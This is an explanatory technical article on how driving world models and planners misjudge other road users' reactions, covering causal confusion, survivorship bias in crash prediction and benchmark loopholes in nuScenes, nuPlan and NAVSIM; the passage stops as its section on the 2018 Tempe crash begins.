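The frequencies in this table are invented. Two cars meet 1,000 times at a spot where one has to give way. If the ego car goes, patient drivers always yield and hurried drivers yield one time in five. The person driving the ego car can usually tell the two types apart, but the model's inputs don't include the cue.

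| Other driver | Encounters | Ego went | Yielded when ego went | Would yield if ego always went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 500 | 450 | 450 | 500 |
| Hurried | 500 | 50 | 10 | 100 |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 460 | 600 |

From these numbers,

P(yield | ego goes) = 460/500 = 92%,

P(yield | do(ego goes)) = 600/1,000 = 60%.

The "do" means that something makes the ego go regardless of what the other driver is like. A model trained on the recordings learns the 92% rate, and it will pass any accuracy test on further recordings because 92% is the true rate in those too. If a planner uses that figure and always goes, the other driver will refuse 40% of the time, five times as often as predicted. If the inputs included the cue, the model could learn the 100% and 20% rates separately, and the problem would disappear.

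The same confusion can make braking look dangerous. Drivers brake hard when a crash is near, so a network trained on recordings can learn that braking raises the risk. To prevent this, Qu and colleagues penalised their risk network whenever it predicted more danger for a recorded plan with extra braking added than for the original plan.

Another version arises when a model uses the ego's whole future path to predict another agent's path. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) does this to estimate how the other agent will respond to a certain action by the ego, which any planner needs to predict. Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022) object in *Interventional Behavior Prediction* that this treats the other driver as if he knew the ego's plan in advance.

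In a simulation by Tang and colleagues, two cars approached a collision point from 15 metres away, the human's at 8 metres a second and the robot's at 5, and the robot then accelerated hard. Predictions conditioned on the robot's full path showed the human always yielding and the cars never colliding. But when the robot was made to follow that path in 10,000 simulated trials, the human sometimes didn't yield, or braked much later than predicted, and some trials ended in collisions. A slower car would normally accelerate like that only if the other had already begun to yield, so conditioning on the acceleration selects the cases in which the human had already begun to yield.

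Their alternative predicts one step at a time,

∏ₜ p(yₜ | y₀, …, yₜ₋₁, x₀, …, xₜ₋₁),

where x is the ego's state and y the other driver's. What he does in the first second can't then depend on what the ego does in the third. They tested this property in Trajectron++, a model that predicts road users' paths, on recorded drives. The ego's movements two to four seconds ahead, and four to six, each improved the predictions for the other agents' first two seconds by about a third as much as its movements in those two seconds did. In a model without the leak, both contributions were practically zero. The leaking model nevertheless scored better on one standard accuracy measure and about the same on two others, so a benchmark could reward the fault.

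Predicting step by step stops future information from leaking in, but it would not correct the 92% in the table, because that error comes from a cue the model never received.

A model can also fail by ignoring the ego's action. *Does the Action Matter?* (2026) points out that in recorded driving, a driver's action is mostly predictable from the preceding motion. A model can therefore forecast accurately while hardly using its action input. It would then predict nearly the same behaviour from others whether the ego brakes or goes, even if its designers meant it to be reactive.

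### When the search chooses other people's moves

Even a correct model is unsafe if the planner searches over outcomes as though it could choose them. In the example of the parked van, 99% of the futures after going contain no collision. A planner that searches for the single best future will find one of these, score going at −1, and go.

*Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) identified this fault in models that treat states, actions and rewards as one long sequence, much as a language model treats words. In the paper's smallest example, one action earns +10 or −10 and another earns +6 or +4, each with equal chance. The second action is better on average, at 5 against 0, but a search for the sequence with the highest return picks the first because it can earn +10.

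They then simulated a car following another that brakes hard half the time, with no warning. A model told to aim for the highest return in its training data crashed every time the leader braked. Their own system learns the ego's behaviour and the world's response separately and chooses the plan with the best worst case,

maxᵢ minⱼ Rᵢⱼ,

where Rᵢⱼ is the return if the ego follows behaviour i and the world responds in way j. It never crashed, and its average return of 78.5 almost matched the 78.6 of the best controller in the data. The advantage was less clear in more realistic simulated driving, where a version of the return-seeking model with a hand-tuned target scored slightly higher (70.4 against 68.5).

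Planning for the worst case also has a drawback, because it gives a one-in-a-million collision the same weight as a likely one, provided the model generates it.

Villaflor and colleagues also cite a chess experiment in which a version of MuZero treated the opponent as an unknown part of the environment. It played far worse than the usual two-player version.

### Too bold or too timid

The invented encounters can also show how different omissions change the plan. Suppose going adds 1 to a plan's score, all else being equal, and a refusal to yield subtracts 5 because the ego vehicle has to brake hard. Waiting leaves the score unchanged.

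| How the model represents the other driver | Predicted chance of refusal | Predicted cost of going | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0% | −1 | Go |
| Non-reactive, on a path through the gap | 100% | 4 | Wait |
| Reacts too benignly | 8% | −0.6 | Go |
| Correct on average | 40% | 1 | Wait |

With the non-reactive model, the planner chooses the right plan here by accident. It would also wait for a driver who was obviously patient, and in dense traffic it might wait indefinitely, which roboticists call the frozen robot problem.

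*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) compares predictions that ignore the ego car's plan with predictions that let other drivers react to it, using the same planner and underlying predictor throughout. When the predictions ignored its plan, the car merged into the next lane in 37.5% of runs. Three methods that let other drivers react, all simpler than the full system, raised this to between 56% and 63%. The full system, which predicts several possible responses and revises their probabilities as each candidate plan unfolds, reached 75%.

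The safety ranking reversed when the car merged from a slip road. It collided in 10% of runs with non-reactive predictions and in 15% to 25% with the three simpler reactive versions, which overestimated how readily other drivers would yield. The full system had no collisions. Each version had only 20 runs, so a difference of 5 percentage points is one crash, and the other drivers were simulated. Results were also mixed for a left turn across traffic, where two of the three simpler reactive versions got stuck more often than the non-reactive one.

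A non-reactive model can also make a planner too bold, because it makes braking look dangerous when another car is behind. *Beyond Simulation* (Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues, 2025) tested a traffic model on a recorded drive in which the ego stops for a yellow light. When the model controlled every vehicle, the ego drove through without slowing. When the ego was made to stop as it had in the recording, the car behind failed to react and ran into it. A policy trained in this simulation would learn that stopping causes crashes. Taking control of the ego away from the model made the simulation noticeably less realistic in about 25% of the 4,393 scenarios tested. The paper suggests that a model that controls every vehicle learns to produce futures that suit them all.

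How long a world model can safely ignore other road users' reactions depends on how quickly they react. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) keeps other road users to their recorded behaviour when it changes the ego vehicle's action, but justifies this only for about the first second, because drivers take roughly that long to notice and respond. To merge or turn across traffic, a planner must look several seconds ahead, well past that limit.

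## Do driving world models foresee collisions with other road users?

The most direct test is to start a model just before a real crash and see whether it predicts one. A team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison ran this test in *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026). Half a second before impact, two widely used models predicted a crash only about one time in ten.

The team blames survivorship bias. The drivers who record the data resolve most conflicts before they become crashes, so nearly every dangerous moment in the recordings ends safely. A model trained on this footage learns what follows danger almost entirely from cases without a crash.

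### A hundred crashes

The two widely used models are *Vista* and *GEM*. *Vista* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is a video model trained on 1,740 hours of driving footage, and its controls include giving it a planned path to follow. *GEM* (Hassan, Stapf and colleagues, 2024) also lets users move or insert objects and change people's poses. The Wisconsin team added a third, the neutral world model, which starts from the same general video generator as Vista but is trained on accident footage as well as ordinary driving.

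The test used 100 dashcam recordings in which the car with the camera was involved in a crash. Each model received a single image and the path the car actually took, but no information about how other road users would move, and generated one video of 25 frames, or about four seconds. The team started the models roughly 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 seconds before impact, then labelled every video by hand as showing a collision or not, with the models' names hidden.

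Collision recall is the share of real crashes for which the model also predicts a crash. When predictions started half a second before impact, recall was 9% for Vista, 12% for GEM and 86% for the neutral model. With 100 scenes, the 95% confidence intervals are about 5–16%, 7–20% and 78–92%, so chance can't explain the gap between the neutral model and the other two. Recall for Vista and GEM was low from all four starting points.

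Half a second is shorter than a driver's usual reaction time, so people have little left to decide. Uncertainty about their choices is therefore a poor explanation for these misses.

### How the models avoided the crash

The team sorted the crash-free videos from the half-second test into four groups:

- **The ego deviates.** The car with the camera leaves the path the model was told to follow, for instance by braking.
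- **The motion freezes.** The other vehicle keeps pace with the ego so that the gap never closes, or the video stops changing or degrades.
- **The other agent deviates.** It swerves, slows down or speeds up in time.
- **The other agent vanishes.** It fades out of the picture.

Ego deviation was the most common outcome for both Vista and GEM. Together with freezing, it accounted for nearly two-thirds of the 100 scenes. The other agent deviated or vanished in about a quarter, so vanishing was not the main problem, but it did happen. When a van crossed the ego vehicle's path, Vista made the van disappear, while GEM brought the ego vehicle to a stop.

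The most common failure was therefore in predicting the ego vehicle, not the other road user. This is just as dangerous for planning. When the planner evaluates keeping going, the model generates a video of the car braking instead, so the planner rates keeping going as safe.

Survivorship bias could produce this failure, because in ordinary footage a car that closes in on an obstacle usually brakes. But Vista also follows instructions badly when there is no danger. *ACT-Bench* (2024) found that it carried out the requested manoeuvre in only 30.72% of cases. The crash test may have made this worse by giving Vista only one image. It can take three, which show how fast things are moving and whether they are speeding up. Gao and colleagues found that three images nearly halved Vista's deviation from the requested path on one dataset but hardly helped on another. The neutral model also received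 one image, but its training had prepared it for that.

### Accident video as training data

The accident footage came from MM-AU, a collection of dashcam videos. *Ctrl-Crash* (2025) had already filtered it and added boxes around road users. *Ctrl-Crash* also generates crash videos, with several possible outcomes from the same first frame, but its generator doesn't take an ego path as input, so a planner can't use it to compare actions.

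The Wisconsin team extracted 6,194 clips of crashes and 1,745 uneventful clips from MM-AU and combined them with 7,700 clips of ordinary driving. After the team repeated clips with turns to balance the data, crashes made up 41% of the training examples.

The team also changed the loss to give road users more weight:

L = E[λ(s) Σ W(ẑ − z)²],  W = 1 + qĀ.

Here z is the encoded real video, ẑ is the model's estimate of it from a noisy version, and λ(s) is a weight that depends on the noise level s. Ā is a map that has high values inside the boxes around road users. The switch q is 1 for frames where the model receives those boxes as input, and 0 otherwise.

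The boost is small, and only slightly larger for small figures than for large ones. The team scales Ā so that its squares add up to 1 over a whole clip, separately for each channel of the encoding. If the boxes cover N positions evenly, each position gets an extra weight of 1/√N. A pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 high covers about 390 of the 64,000 positions in an encoded clip, so the weight at each of those positions rises from 1 to about 1.05. For a vehicle with 16 times the pedestrian's area, it would rise to about 1.01.

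To test the loss, the team took 158 ordinary scenes and prescribed new paths for a vehicle or a pedestrian. Some paths led into a conflict with the ego vehicle, and others avoided one. With the extra weight, the generated road users followed these paths more closely, and pedestrians improved more than vehicles. Pedestrians still moved sideways only about 84% as far as prescribed, compared with 96% for vehicles.

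This experiment doesn't explain the 86% recall, because the model was given the pedestrian's future path. The extra weight applies only to frames for which the model receives boxes, and the crash test supplied none. The loss mainly teaches the model to draw people at the positions it is given, so the accident footage is the likelier reason for the better recall. Vista's results also suggest this, since Gao and colleagues had already given extra weight to moving regions and Vista still missed 91 of the 100 crashes.

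### False alarms, near misses and a possible leak

A model can achieve high recall by predicting crashes everywhere. The team tested for this on 50 uneventful clips from the accident videos. The neutral model predicted a crash in 8% of them, compared with 2% for Vista and GEM. On 100 clips of ordinary driving from nuScenes, a public dataset, no model exceeded 1%. The neutral model had therefore not simply learned to predict a crash in all dashcam footage of this kind.

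Even a 1% false-alarm rate would matter on the road. Suppose one four-second clip in 10,000 leads to a crash. A model with that false-alarm rate and 86% recall would be wrong about more than 99% of the crashes it predicted. Braking at every warning might still be worthwhile, since a crash is so much worse than a delay, but the car would brake unnecessarily about every seven minutes.

The uneventful clips came from the earliest part of each accident video, before the danger began. The test therefore shows that the model can tell an imminent crash from calm driving, but not that it can tell a crash from a near miss, which planners often need to do. The 100 crash scenes were also chosen because they ended in a crash. Some may have looked just like near misses half a second earlier. If so, a well-calibrated model should score below 100%.

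The recorded path may also have revealed the collision to the models. They received the ego's position at four moments, about 0.8, 1.7, 2.5 and 3.3 seconds after the start. In the half-second test, all four come after the impact, so they could show that the car had stopped abruptly or been knocked sideways. The neutral model had trained on thousands of crash clips with such paths and could have learned to recognise a crash from its aftermath. Tang and colleagues found a similar leak in models that predict other drivers from the ego's future path. Tests on calm clips can't detect this kind of leak, because the paths in those clips contain no crash aftermath.

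### From prediction to choice

The team's planning tests avoid this leak, since the candidate paths in them are proposals or recordings without a crash. For each candidate, the model generates a video, a detector looks for road users in it, and a formula scores the result:

R = S(5T + 5P + 2C)/12.

S is 1 if nobody comes within half a metre of the car. If someone does, S is at most 0.5, and the sooner it happens, the lower S is. T measures how long the car keeps a wider margin, and C measures comfort. P rewards progress if carrying on looks safe in the model's own prediction, and slowing down if it doesn't.

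A missed crash therefore makes carrying on look safe and braking look like wasted time. In one example with a crossing pedestrian dummy, carrying on scored 0.75 and braking 0.59 under Vista's predictions, compared with 0.06 and 0.98 under the neutral model's.

The larger planning test used 200 scenes from the NAVSIM benchmark. In each, one of two driving systems had proposed a path that scored above 0.9 and the other a path that scored below 0.2. The paths chosen with Vista averaged 0.637 and those chosen with the neutral model averaged 0.783. Always choosing the better path would have given an average of 0.959. Given the cut-offs, Vista picked the better path in roughly 58% to 66% of scenes and the neutral model in 77% to 82%, compared with 50% by chance. The test included only scenes in which the two paths' scores differed greatly, so the gain in everyday driving would be smaller.

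In six field trials, the team drove a van towards a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart while someone pulled the cart across the road, in some trials from behind a parked vehicle. From each trial, the team picked five images from before the dummy began to cross and five from the response stage, when the dummy was crossing and the driver was slowing down. The models had to choose between carrying on and braking, and the driver's own action counted as correct.

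| Stage | Vista | Neutral model |
|---|---|---|
| Before the crossing | 100% | 90% |
| Response | 30% | 100% |

All three of the neutral model's errors were decisions to brake in the last image before the dummy moved. Vista tended to keep the dummy at a constant distance while the van drove on, the same freezing failure as in the crash test.

The difference is large, but the 30 images per stage come from only six crossings, so they are not independent. The models also never controlled the van. The neutral model takes about 23 seconds to generate one video, and in that time a van moving at 3 metres a second travels about 70 metres. A dummy on a cart can't hesitate or step back from the van, as a person might. The trials test whether a model can continue a movement that has already begun, which is easier than predicting whether someone will step out.

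### Safe recordings or unpredictable people?

These results suggest that Vista and GEM miss crashes because they have learned that drivers very reliably avoid them. The models apply this regularity even to plans in which the ego does nothing to avoid a crash. The results are also evidence against the idea that models miss crashes because people are hard to predict. People in accident videos are no more predictable than people in ordinary traffic, yet the model trained on those videos did far better.

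The evidence for this explanation is confounded, because the neutral model differs from the others in several ways, including its loss and its training on clips from the same collection that supplied the test. Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025), in *ReSim*, had reached the same diagnosis more than a year earlier, writing that training only on expert driving leads to "consistently safe yet inaccurate imaginations". They also isolated the effect of the data by training one version of their model on real footage plus 88,000 clips from the CARLA simulator, some with random steering and speed, and another without the simulated clips.

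Both versions then chose between two plans in 300 difficult NAVSIM scenes. The full model's choices scored 74.1 out of 100, and the version without simulated clips scored 69.7. Choosing with Vista's own confidence measure scored 59.2, worse than averaging the two plans (66.8). The simulated clips of bad driving therefore helped, but they account for only 4.4 of the 14.9 points between the full model and Vista.

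Qu and colleagues trained their risk predictor on simulated failures, and it predicted recorded collisions without false alarms on collision-free driving. Like the Wisconsin team's recall figures, this result covers only recorded crashes. Recall may be lower for a planner's own crashes, because a planner favours plans whose dangers the model fails to predict.

### Newer models

Nobody seems to have independently replicated the crash test yet, or reported a comparable recall figure for newer models. Other results suggest that some of the faults have shrunk.

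*BirdDreams* (Seo, Seo et al., 2026) generates the camera view together with a simple overhead map of the scene, which makes it easier for the model to follow a given path. On nuScenes, its average position error was 49% lower than Vista's and 38% lower than GEM's, so ego deviation should be less common. When a manoeuvre leaves other road users no room to react, the generated video can end in a crash, though in one scene this happened with one random seed and not with another. The training data included no separate collection of accident video, so a model may not need one to show crashes.

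Seo and colleagues retrained an older model, which predicts only the camera view, to compare it with BirdDreams. Vehicles still vanished in the older model's videos. Human raters watched pairs of videos and listed the faults of the one they liked less. They reported impossible motion, which includes sudden disappearance, in 27% of comparisons for the camera-only model and 9% for BirdDreams.

Some newer models focus on how other drivers respond. *ReactDrive* (2026) describes a model that infers these responses from the ego's actions, and gives an example in which the other vehicle keeps its speed and a collision follows. *CausalDrive* (2026) tested forced cut-ins with a text setting that made other drivers "polite". They yielded in 82.0% of cases, and the remaining 18.0% counted as false collisions. This scoring reverses the Wisconsin test. It treats making room for an aggressive driver as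 always correct, so a model with the optimistic bias of Vista and GEM could score well.

Waymo says that its world model can simulate extremely rare events, such as a tornado or an encounter with an elephant. Generating these events on request does not show that the model can predict a crash without being prompted to.

General video models also have trouble making the outcome depend on the action. In *What-If World*, Cai, Song and colleagues (2026) gave nine of them 319 pairs of prompts that differed in one physical detail, such as whether a car pulls away gently or as hard as it can. Another AI model judged whether the two videos differed as they should. The best model, Grok Imagine, passed 51.7% of the checks on pairs, and the four open models averaged 27.8%. Videos that looked fine on their own often failed the comparison. HunyuanVideo 1.5, for example, passed 64.4% of the physics checks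 on single videos but only 12.2% of those on pairs. When the prompts differed in whether the ego car accelerated before or after the car in front, the gap between the two cars could end up almost the same in both videos.

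## Can a driving planner score well while ignoring everyone else?

Researchers rarely test a model by starting it just before a crash. They normally compare driving planners by their scores on public benchmarks. If a planner can score well while ignoring other road users, researchers have little reason to notice that its world model leaves them out. Most of the planners shown to score well this way have no learned world model, but planners that do have one are compared on the same benchmarks.

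### A planner with no view of the road

The nuScenes dataset contains 1,000 short drives, mostly from Boston and Singapore. The usual planning test on it is open-loop, meaning that a program compares the planner's proposed path with the recording, but the car never follows that path. The L2 error is the average distance between the proposed positions and the human driver's over the next three seconds. The collision rate measures how often the car would overlap another road user in the recording if it followed the proposed path.

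In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested how well a planner could do without camera or lidar data. Their small network received only 21 numbers: the car's last four positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to go left, right or straight on. Its average L2 error was 0.29 metres, lower than the 0.37 metres of VAD, the best full system in the comparison.

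The network had no information about other road users, and its collision rate was 0.19%, slightly worse than VAD's 0.14%. The difference is two or three samples out of 4,819. UniAD, another full system, tracked other road users but had a rate of 0.31%, so it seemed to hit more of them than the network did.

The network could score well while ignoring other road users because the ego vehicle's own motion reflects how its human driver reacted to them. If a pedestrian steps out, the driver soon brakes, and a network that continues the braking appears to respond to the pedestrian. The human drivers also hit nobody, so a plan close to their path is almost always safe. The command adds a little information about that path, because "left" means the driver went on to move more than 2 metres left within three seconds.

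In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) found that full planners also relied on the car's own motion as a shortcut. When they gave VAD blank images, it could no longer detect any objects, but its L2 error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. Halving the speed it received raised the error to 3.19 metres. One reason is that 73.9% of nuScenes is straight driving, where carrying on as before usually works.

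The blind planner looks worse when judged by collision rate. For plans three seconds long, blank images raised VAD's collision rate from 0.67% to 1.21%, or from about 34 to 62 of the 5,119 samples. In a version of VAD that received no information about the ego vehicle's motion, blank images raised the average rate from 1.09% to 7.63%. Perception therefore did prevent collisions, but in so few samples that it would hardly affect a ranking by L2 error.

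### Repairing the collision count

The usual collision rate had faults of its own. For a three-second plan, checked at N = 6 steps, it was

(1/N) Σᵢ Iᵢ,

where Iᵢ is 1 if the ego overlaps someone at step i. A plan that ran through a pedestrian at one step therefore counted as a sixth of a collision. Li and colleagues counted it as a whole one. They also turned the ego's outline to follow the path, since earlier programs kept it facing the same way through a bend, and they checked for overlaps on a grid of 10-centimetre cells instead of 50. Zhai and colleagues had found that the coarser grid reported collisions for about 2% of the human drivers' own paths. VAD and the blind network differed by only 0.05 percentage points.

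Even the corrected collision count did not separate blind planners from the others. Li and colleagues trained their own blind network, this time without the past positions. Its collision rate was 0.37%, the same as UniAD's and close to VAD's 0.33%. A new measure, how often the path crosses the edge of the road, did separate them. The rate was 2.93% for the blind network, 2.47% for VAD and 1.59% for UniAD. But that measure detects planners that lack information about the road, which is a different fault from ignoring people.

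Avoiding other road users can also conflict with staying on the road. UniAD has an optional last step that pushes the planned path away from them. In the released version, this step lowered the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the rate of crossing the road's edge from 1.72% to 7.83%.

### Traffic on rails

In a closed-loop test, the ego follows its plan and then has to plan again from wherever it ends up. The nuPlan benchmark, which draws on 1,300 hours of recorded driving, does this for 15 seconds at a time. It simulates trajectories without images: road users are boxes on a map, and the planner receives their exact positions and speeds. In one version, everyone else replays their recorded path whatever the ego does, which is called log replay. In the other, vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for keeping a safe distance:

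dv/dt = a[1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²].

A vehicle travelling at speed v accelerates at a rate of up to a until it nears its target speed v₀, and the exponent δ controls how sharply it eases off. It brakes when the gap s to the vehicle in front shrinks towards the safety margin s\*.

A planner that ignores other agents can score well in open-loop tests, but it loses much of that advantage in closed loop. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) built PDM-Open, a network that received only the ego's recent motion and the centre line of its route. It had the highest open-loop score of the planners they compared, at 86 out of 100. In closed loop it scored 50 with replayed traffic and 54 with reactive traffic.

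The planner PDM-Closed tries 15 candidate plans, combining five speeds with three positions in the lane. It simulates each plan for four seconds, with all other road users keeping their present speed and direction. It picks the plan that scores best on a formula much like the nuPlan benchmark's own, and brakes hard if even that plan leads to a predicted collision within two seconds. PDM-Closed scored 93 with replayed traffic and 92 with reactive traffic, while the best learned planner scored 73 and 72. A hybrid version with the same closed-loop driving won the 2023 nuPlan challenge.

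The planner PDM-Closed has the positions of all other agents, but in its rollouts none of them respond to the ego vehicle. Vasudevan, Peri and colleagues (2024) call this assumption a "world-on-rails" model in *Planning with Adaptive World Models for Autonomous Driving*. When Dauner and colleagues removed PDM-Closed's forecasting step, its score with reactive traffic fell only from 92 to 86.

Such a crude forecast can work because the planner replans ten times a second. The planner also has little need to negotiate with the simulated traffic. Dauner and colleagues write that replayed vehicles behave too aggressively, because they ignore the ego vehicle, and that rule-following ones are unrealistically passive. When other drivers are passive, a planner loses little by assuming that the vehicle behind it will brake.

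In a control run, the human driver's recorded path scored 94 with replayed traffic but only 80 with reactive, rule-following traffic, 12 points below PDM-Closed. The drop suggests how far the rule-following traffic departs from real traffic. It doesn't mean that people drive worse than PDM-Closed, because a real driver would have adjusted to the altered traffic.

### Letting the other cars react

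Vasudevan and colleagues kept PDM-Closed's search and replaced its world model. Their network uses two seconds of observed traffic to predict five settings of the Intelligent Driver Model, including how close drivers follow and how hard they brake. The planner then simulates the other vehicles with those settings, so they slow down if the ego vehicle pulls in front of them. The settings that best fitted the recordings had a minimum gap of 2 metres in Pittsburgh and 1 metre in Boston.

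| Scenarios | Traffic | PDM-Closed | Adaptive planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Replayed | 92.5 | 93.2 |
| Standard | Reactive | 91.8 | 93.5 |
| Hard | Replayed | 65.1 | 73.3 |
| Hard | Reactive | 75.2 | 78.9 |

The largest gain, about 8 points, came on the hard scenarios with replayed traffic, where no other agent reacts to the ego, so predicting such reactions can't explain the gain. The model may forecast the recorded traffic better, since real vehicles slow down for one another.

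The gains with reactive traffic are also hard to interpret, because the planner's world model predicts other drivers with the same formula the simulator uses to move them. The simulator also gives every vehicle the same settings, so learning that drivers in Boston follow the car ahead more closely does little to improve a planner's score. Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can't produce lane changes or merges.

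Later work on nuPlan confirms that the simulated drivers' behaviour affects planners' scores. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces the formula with learned traffic behaviour, and learning-based planners scored clearly better on it than on the original benchmark. *MDG* (2025) still reports PDM-Closed slightly ahead of its own learned planner on the original benchmark.

*Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) describes interPlan, a harder set of 80 scenarios that includes jaywalkers and lane changes in dense traffic. According to *AGENTS-LLM* (2025), planners have room for improvement on these scenarios. PDM-Closed brakes and stays put when every candidate plan breaks a rule.

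### When modelling other people is the task

An entry in the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge can't score well while ignoring other road users, because the task is to simulate them. Each entry generates 32 possible futures for each recorded scene. The realism score reflects how probable the real future was according to those simulations. It combines nine measures, including speed, distance to the nearest object, collisions and leaving the road.

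A simulation that is realistic when one model controls everyone can still be a poor place to train or test a planner. Schofield and colleagues, whose simulated traffic ran into an ego that stopped for a yellow light, measured how common such failures are. They simulated each scene twice, once with the model controlling everyone and once with the ego replaying its real path. They called the simulation confused if the realism score fell by more than 0.05 in the second run, either for the whole scene or for the other road users alone.

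| Traffic model | Realism | Scenes with confusion |
|---|---|---|
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.662 | 16.7% |
| GUMP | 0.702 | 35.6% |
| SMART | 0.746 | 0.6% |

GUMP beats TrafficBots on the challenge's own measure, but losing control of the ego disrupts its simulation more than twice as often. The challenge also scores only some of the road users in each scene and can leave out ones that affect the ego. Including these road users raised TrafficBots' rate from 16.7% to the roughly 25% given earlier. They matter most to a planner, and their simulated behaviour was also 68% more sensitive to the loss of control.

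Schofield and colleagues' simple repair is to give each road user a one in ten chance of following its recorded path during training, so the model has to handle neighbours it doesn't control. This cut TrafficBots' confusion rate from 16.7% to 7.2% and barely changed its realism, which fell from 0.662 to 0.655.

The ego always follows its recorded path in this test, so a model whose drivers ignored it could still pass, since their usual behaviour already fits that path. SMART's 0.6% could therefore mean either that the model is robust or that its drivers ignore the ego. Schofield and colleagues attribute the result to SMART's training, in which the model always predicts from recorded histories and never controls the whole scene.

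### Driving from memory

NAVSIM, the benchmark on which the neutral model chose better paths than Vista, was meant to close the nuScenes loophole. Its designers removed scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed, and they replaced L2 error with a score for safe driving. *S2Planner* (2026) explains that in the first version, the planner proposes one four-second path and everyone else follows their recorded motion. The score for each scene weights progress, safety margin and comfort 5:5:2, as the Wisconsin team's formula does, and multiplies the result by one factor for causing no collision and another for staying on the drivable area. A network that is given only the ego's motion scores 66.4 out of 100, far below the best planners, so the designers closed the original loophole.

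*Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) replaced the camera input of DrivoR, a leading camera-based planner, with stored impressions from up to ten other drives within 20 metres of the same spot, mostly from weeks earlier or later. These can show the road layout and how busy a place tends to be, but not who is there now. Each row of the table uses a different scale, so scores can only be compared within a row.

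| Test | Cameras | Memory | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM v1 | 93.7 | 91.1 | 72.9 |
| NAVSIM v2 | 46.7 | 45.0 | 28.3 |
| HUGSIM | 36.4 | 32.2 | 29.1 |
| RealEngine, ordinary closed loop | 88.2 | 72.3 | 55.1 |
| RealEngine, inserted road users | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |
| Bench2Drive | 61.0 | 34.7 | 11.6 |

On NAVSIM v1, a planner with no view of the current traffic loses only 2.6 points. Löwens and colleagues examined scenes in which it stopped for a crosswalk or a red light, and found that the car was already braking at the start of most of them. As in nuScenes, the car's initial motion reveals what it will do next, but here the planner also has a memory of the crosswalk.

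The planner also drives slowly where traffic is usually dense. The scoring formula favors this caution, because giving up a tenth of the possible progress lowers a scene's score by about 4 points, whereas causing a collision can reduce it to zero. Driving slowly doesn't fully make up for not seeing other agents, since the no-collision score still fell from 99.0 to 98.3. The shortfall from a perfect score grew by 70%, but the difference is easy to overlook on a 100-point scale.

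These results show that a planner can score well on the benchmark while ignoring traffic, but they don't show that camera-based planners do ignore it. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* found that removing all surrounding vehicles made driving models perform worse, although an empty road should be easier, so those models were using the other vehicles in some way.

### Tests that require a reaction

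NAVSIM v2 adds a second stage, described in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025). It uses images generated in advance from places where the ego vehicle might be four seconds later. The planner continues from each place, and the score gives most weight to the places closest to where its first plan ended. This approximates closed-loop testing with about a sixth of the planning steps. Across 83 planners, the new score accounted for 80% of the variation in nuPlan's closed-loop scores, compared with 70% for the best open-loop method.

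As the table shows, this hardly helps against a planner that drives from memory. Each second stage starts from a position that breaks no rules and comes with a plausible recent motion, so the planner gets fresh hints and never has to continue from its own mistakes. The agreement is also with nuPlan, a simulator whose drivers follow a formula, and Cao and colleagues claim no link to performance on real roads. PDM-Closed ranked first on their March 2026 leaderboard, and it still used everyone's exact positions and assumed that they would keep a constant speed.

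Ignoring other road users lowers scores much more on Bench2Drive. It runs 220 routes in the CARLA simulator, with 44 kinds of interaction, and the car starts each route standing still, so the planner can't infer anything from its initial speed. The blind network from 2023 completes none of the routes. Of the 30 routes involving pedestrians and cyclists, DrivoR succeeded on 11 with cameras (36.7%) and one from memory (3.3%). The gap was similar on routes with cut-ins and sudden obstacles.

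In RealEngine's ordinary closed-loop test, the traffic doesn't react and the time span is as short as in NAVSIM, yet the memory planner falls 16 points behind, probably because the human driver's speed is available only at the first step. When RealEngine inserts extra road users, the gap grows to 26 points, though that comparison rests on 21 tests. HUGSIM runs for up to 56 seconds, but the gap is only 4 points because its routes are mostly straight and involve little interaction. A long closed-loop test can still be easy for a blind planner if no other road user gets in its way.

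A planner can still rely on shortcuts when it is tested in a closed loop. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) traces its own planner's failures in CARLA to shortcuts the planner had learned, even though its scores were among the best.

Today's benchmarks range from NAVSIM, which gives little reward for noticing the current traffic, to Bench2Drive, where a planner that can't see the traffic fails most routes. Researchers still rely heavily on the more lenient benchmarks. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (November 2026) reports results on NAVSIM v2's reactive scenes, but it also applies the v2 score to 12,146 scenes with replayed traffic, a practice that Cao and colleagues discourage.

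Predicting how people will respond to the ego vehicle adds even less to a planner's score than detecting them. In NAVSIM v2, the other vehicles react by formula, and pedestrians follow their recorded paths whatever the car does. A world model that treats pedestrians as non-reactive is therefore right on this benchmark, and one that predicts a pedestrian will step back from an approaching car loses points.

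## What do accidents with automated vehicles show?

Unlike pedestrians in many benchmarks, those on public roads don't follow recorded paths. After an accident, investigators can sometimes reconstruct how the car's software represented the person it hit. The two best-documented cases are a death in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and a serious injury in San Francisco in 2023. In both, the car detected the pedestrian several seconds before hitting her. The software then made errors in what it predicted or inferred about her, and most of these errors came from rules engineers had chosen rather than from a learned world model.

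### Tempe: a pedestrian the software never recognised

Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk, when a test car run by Uber's self-driving unit hit her at 39 mph. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) set out the car's data second by second in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

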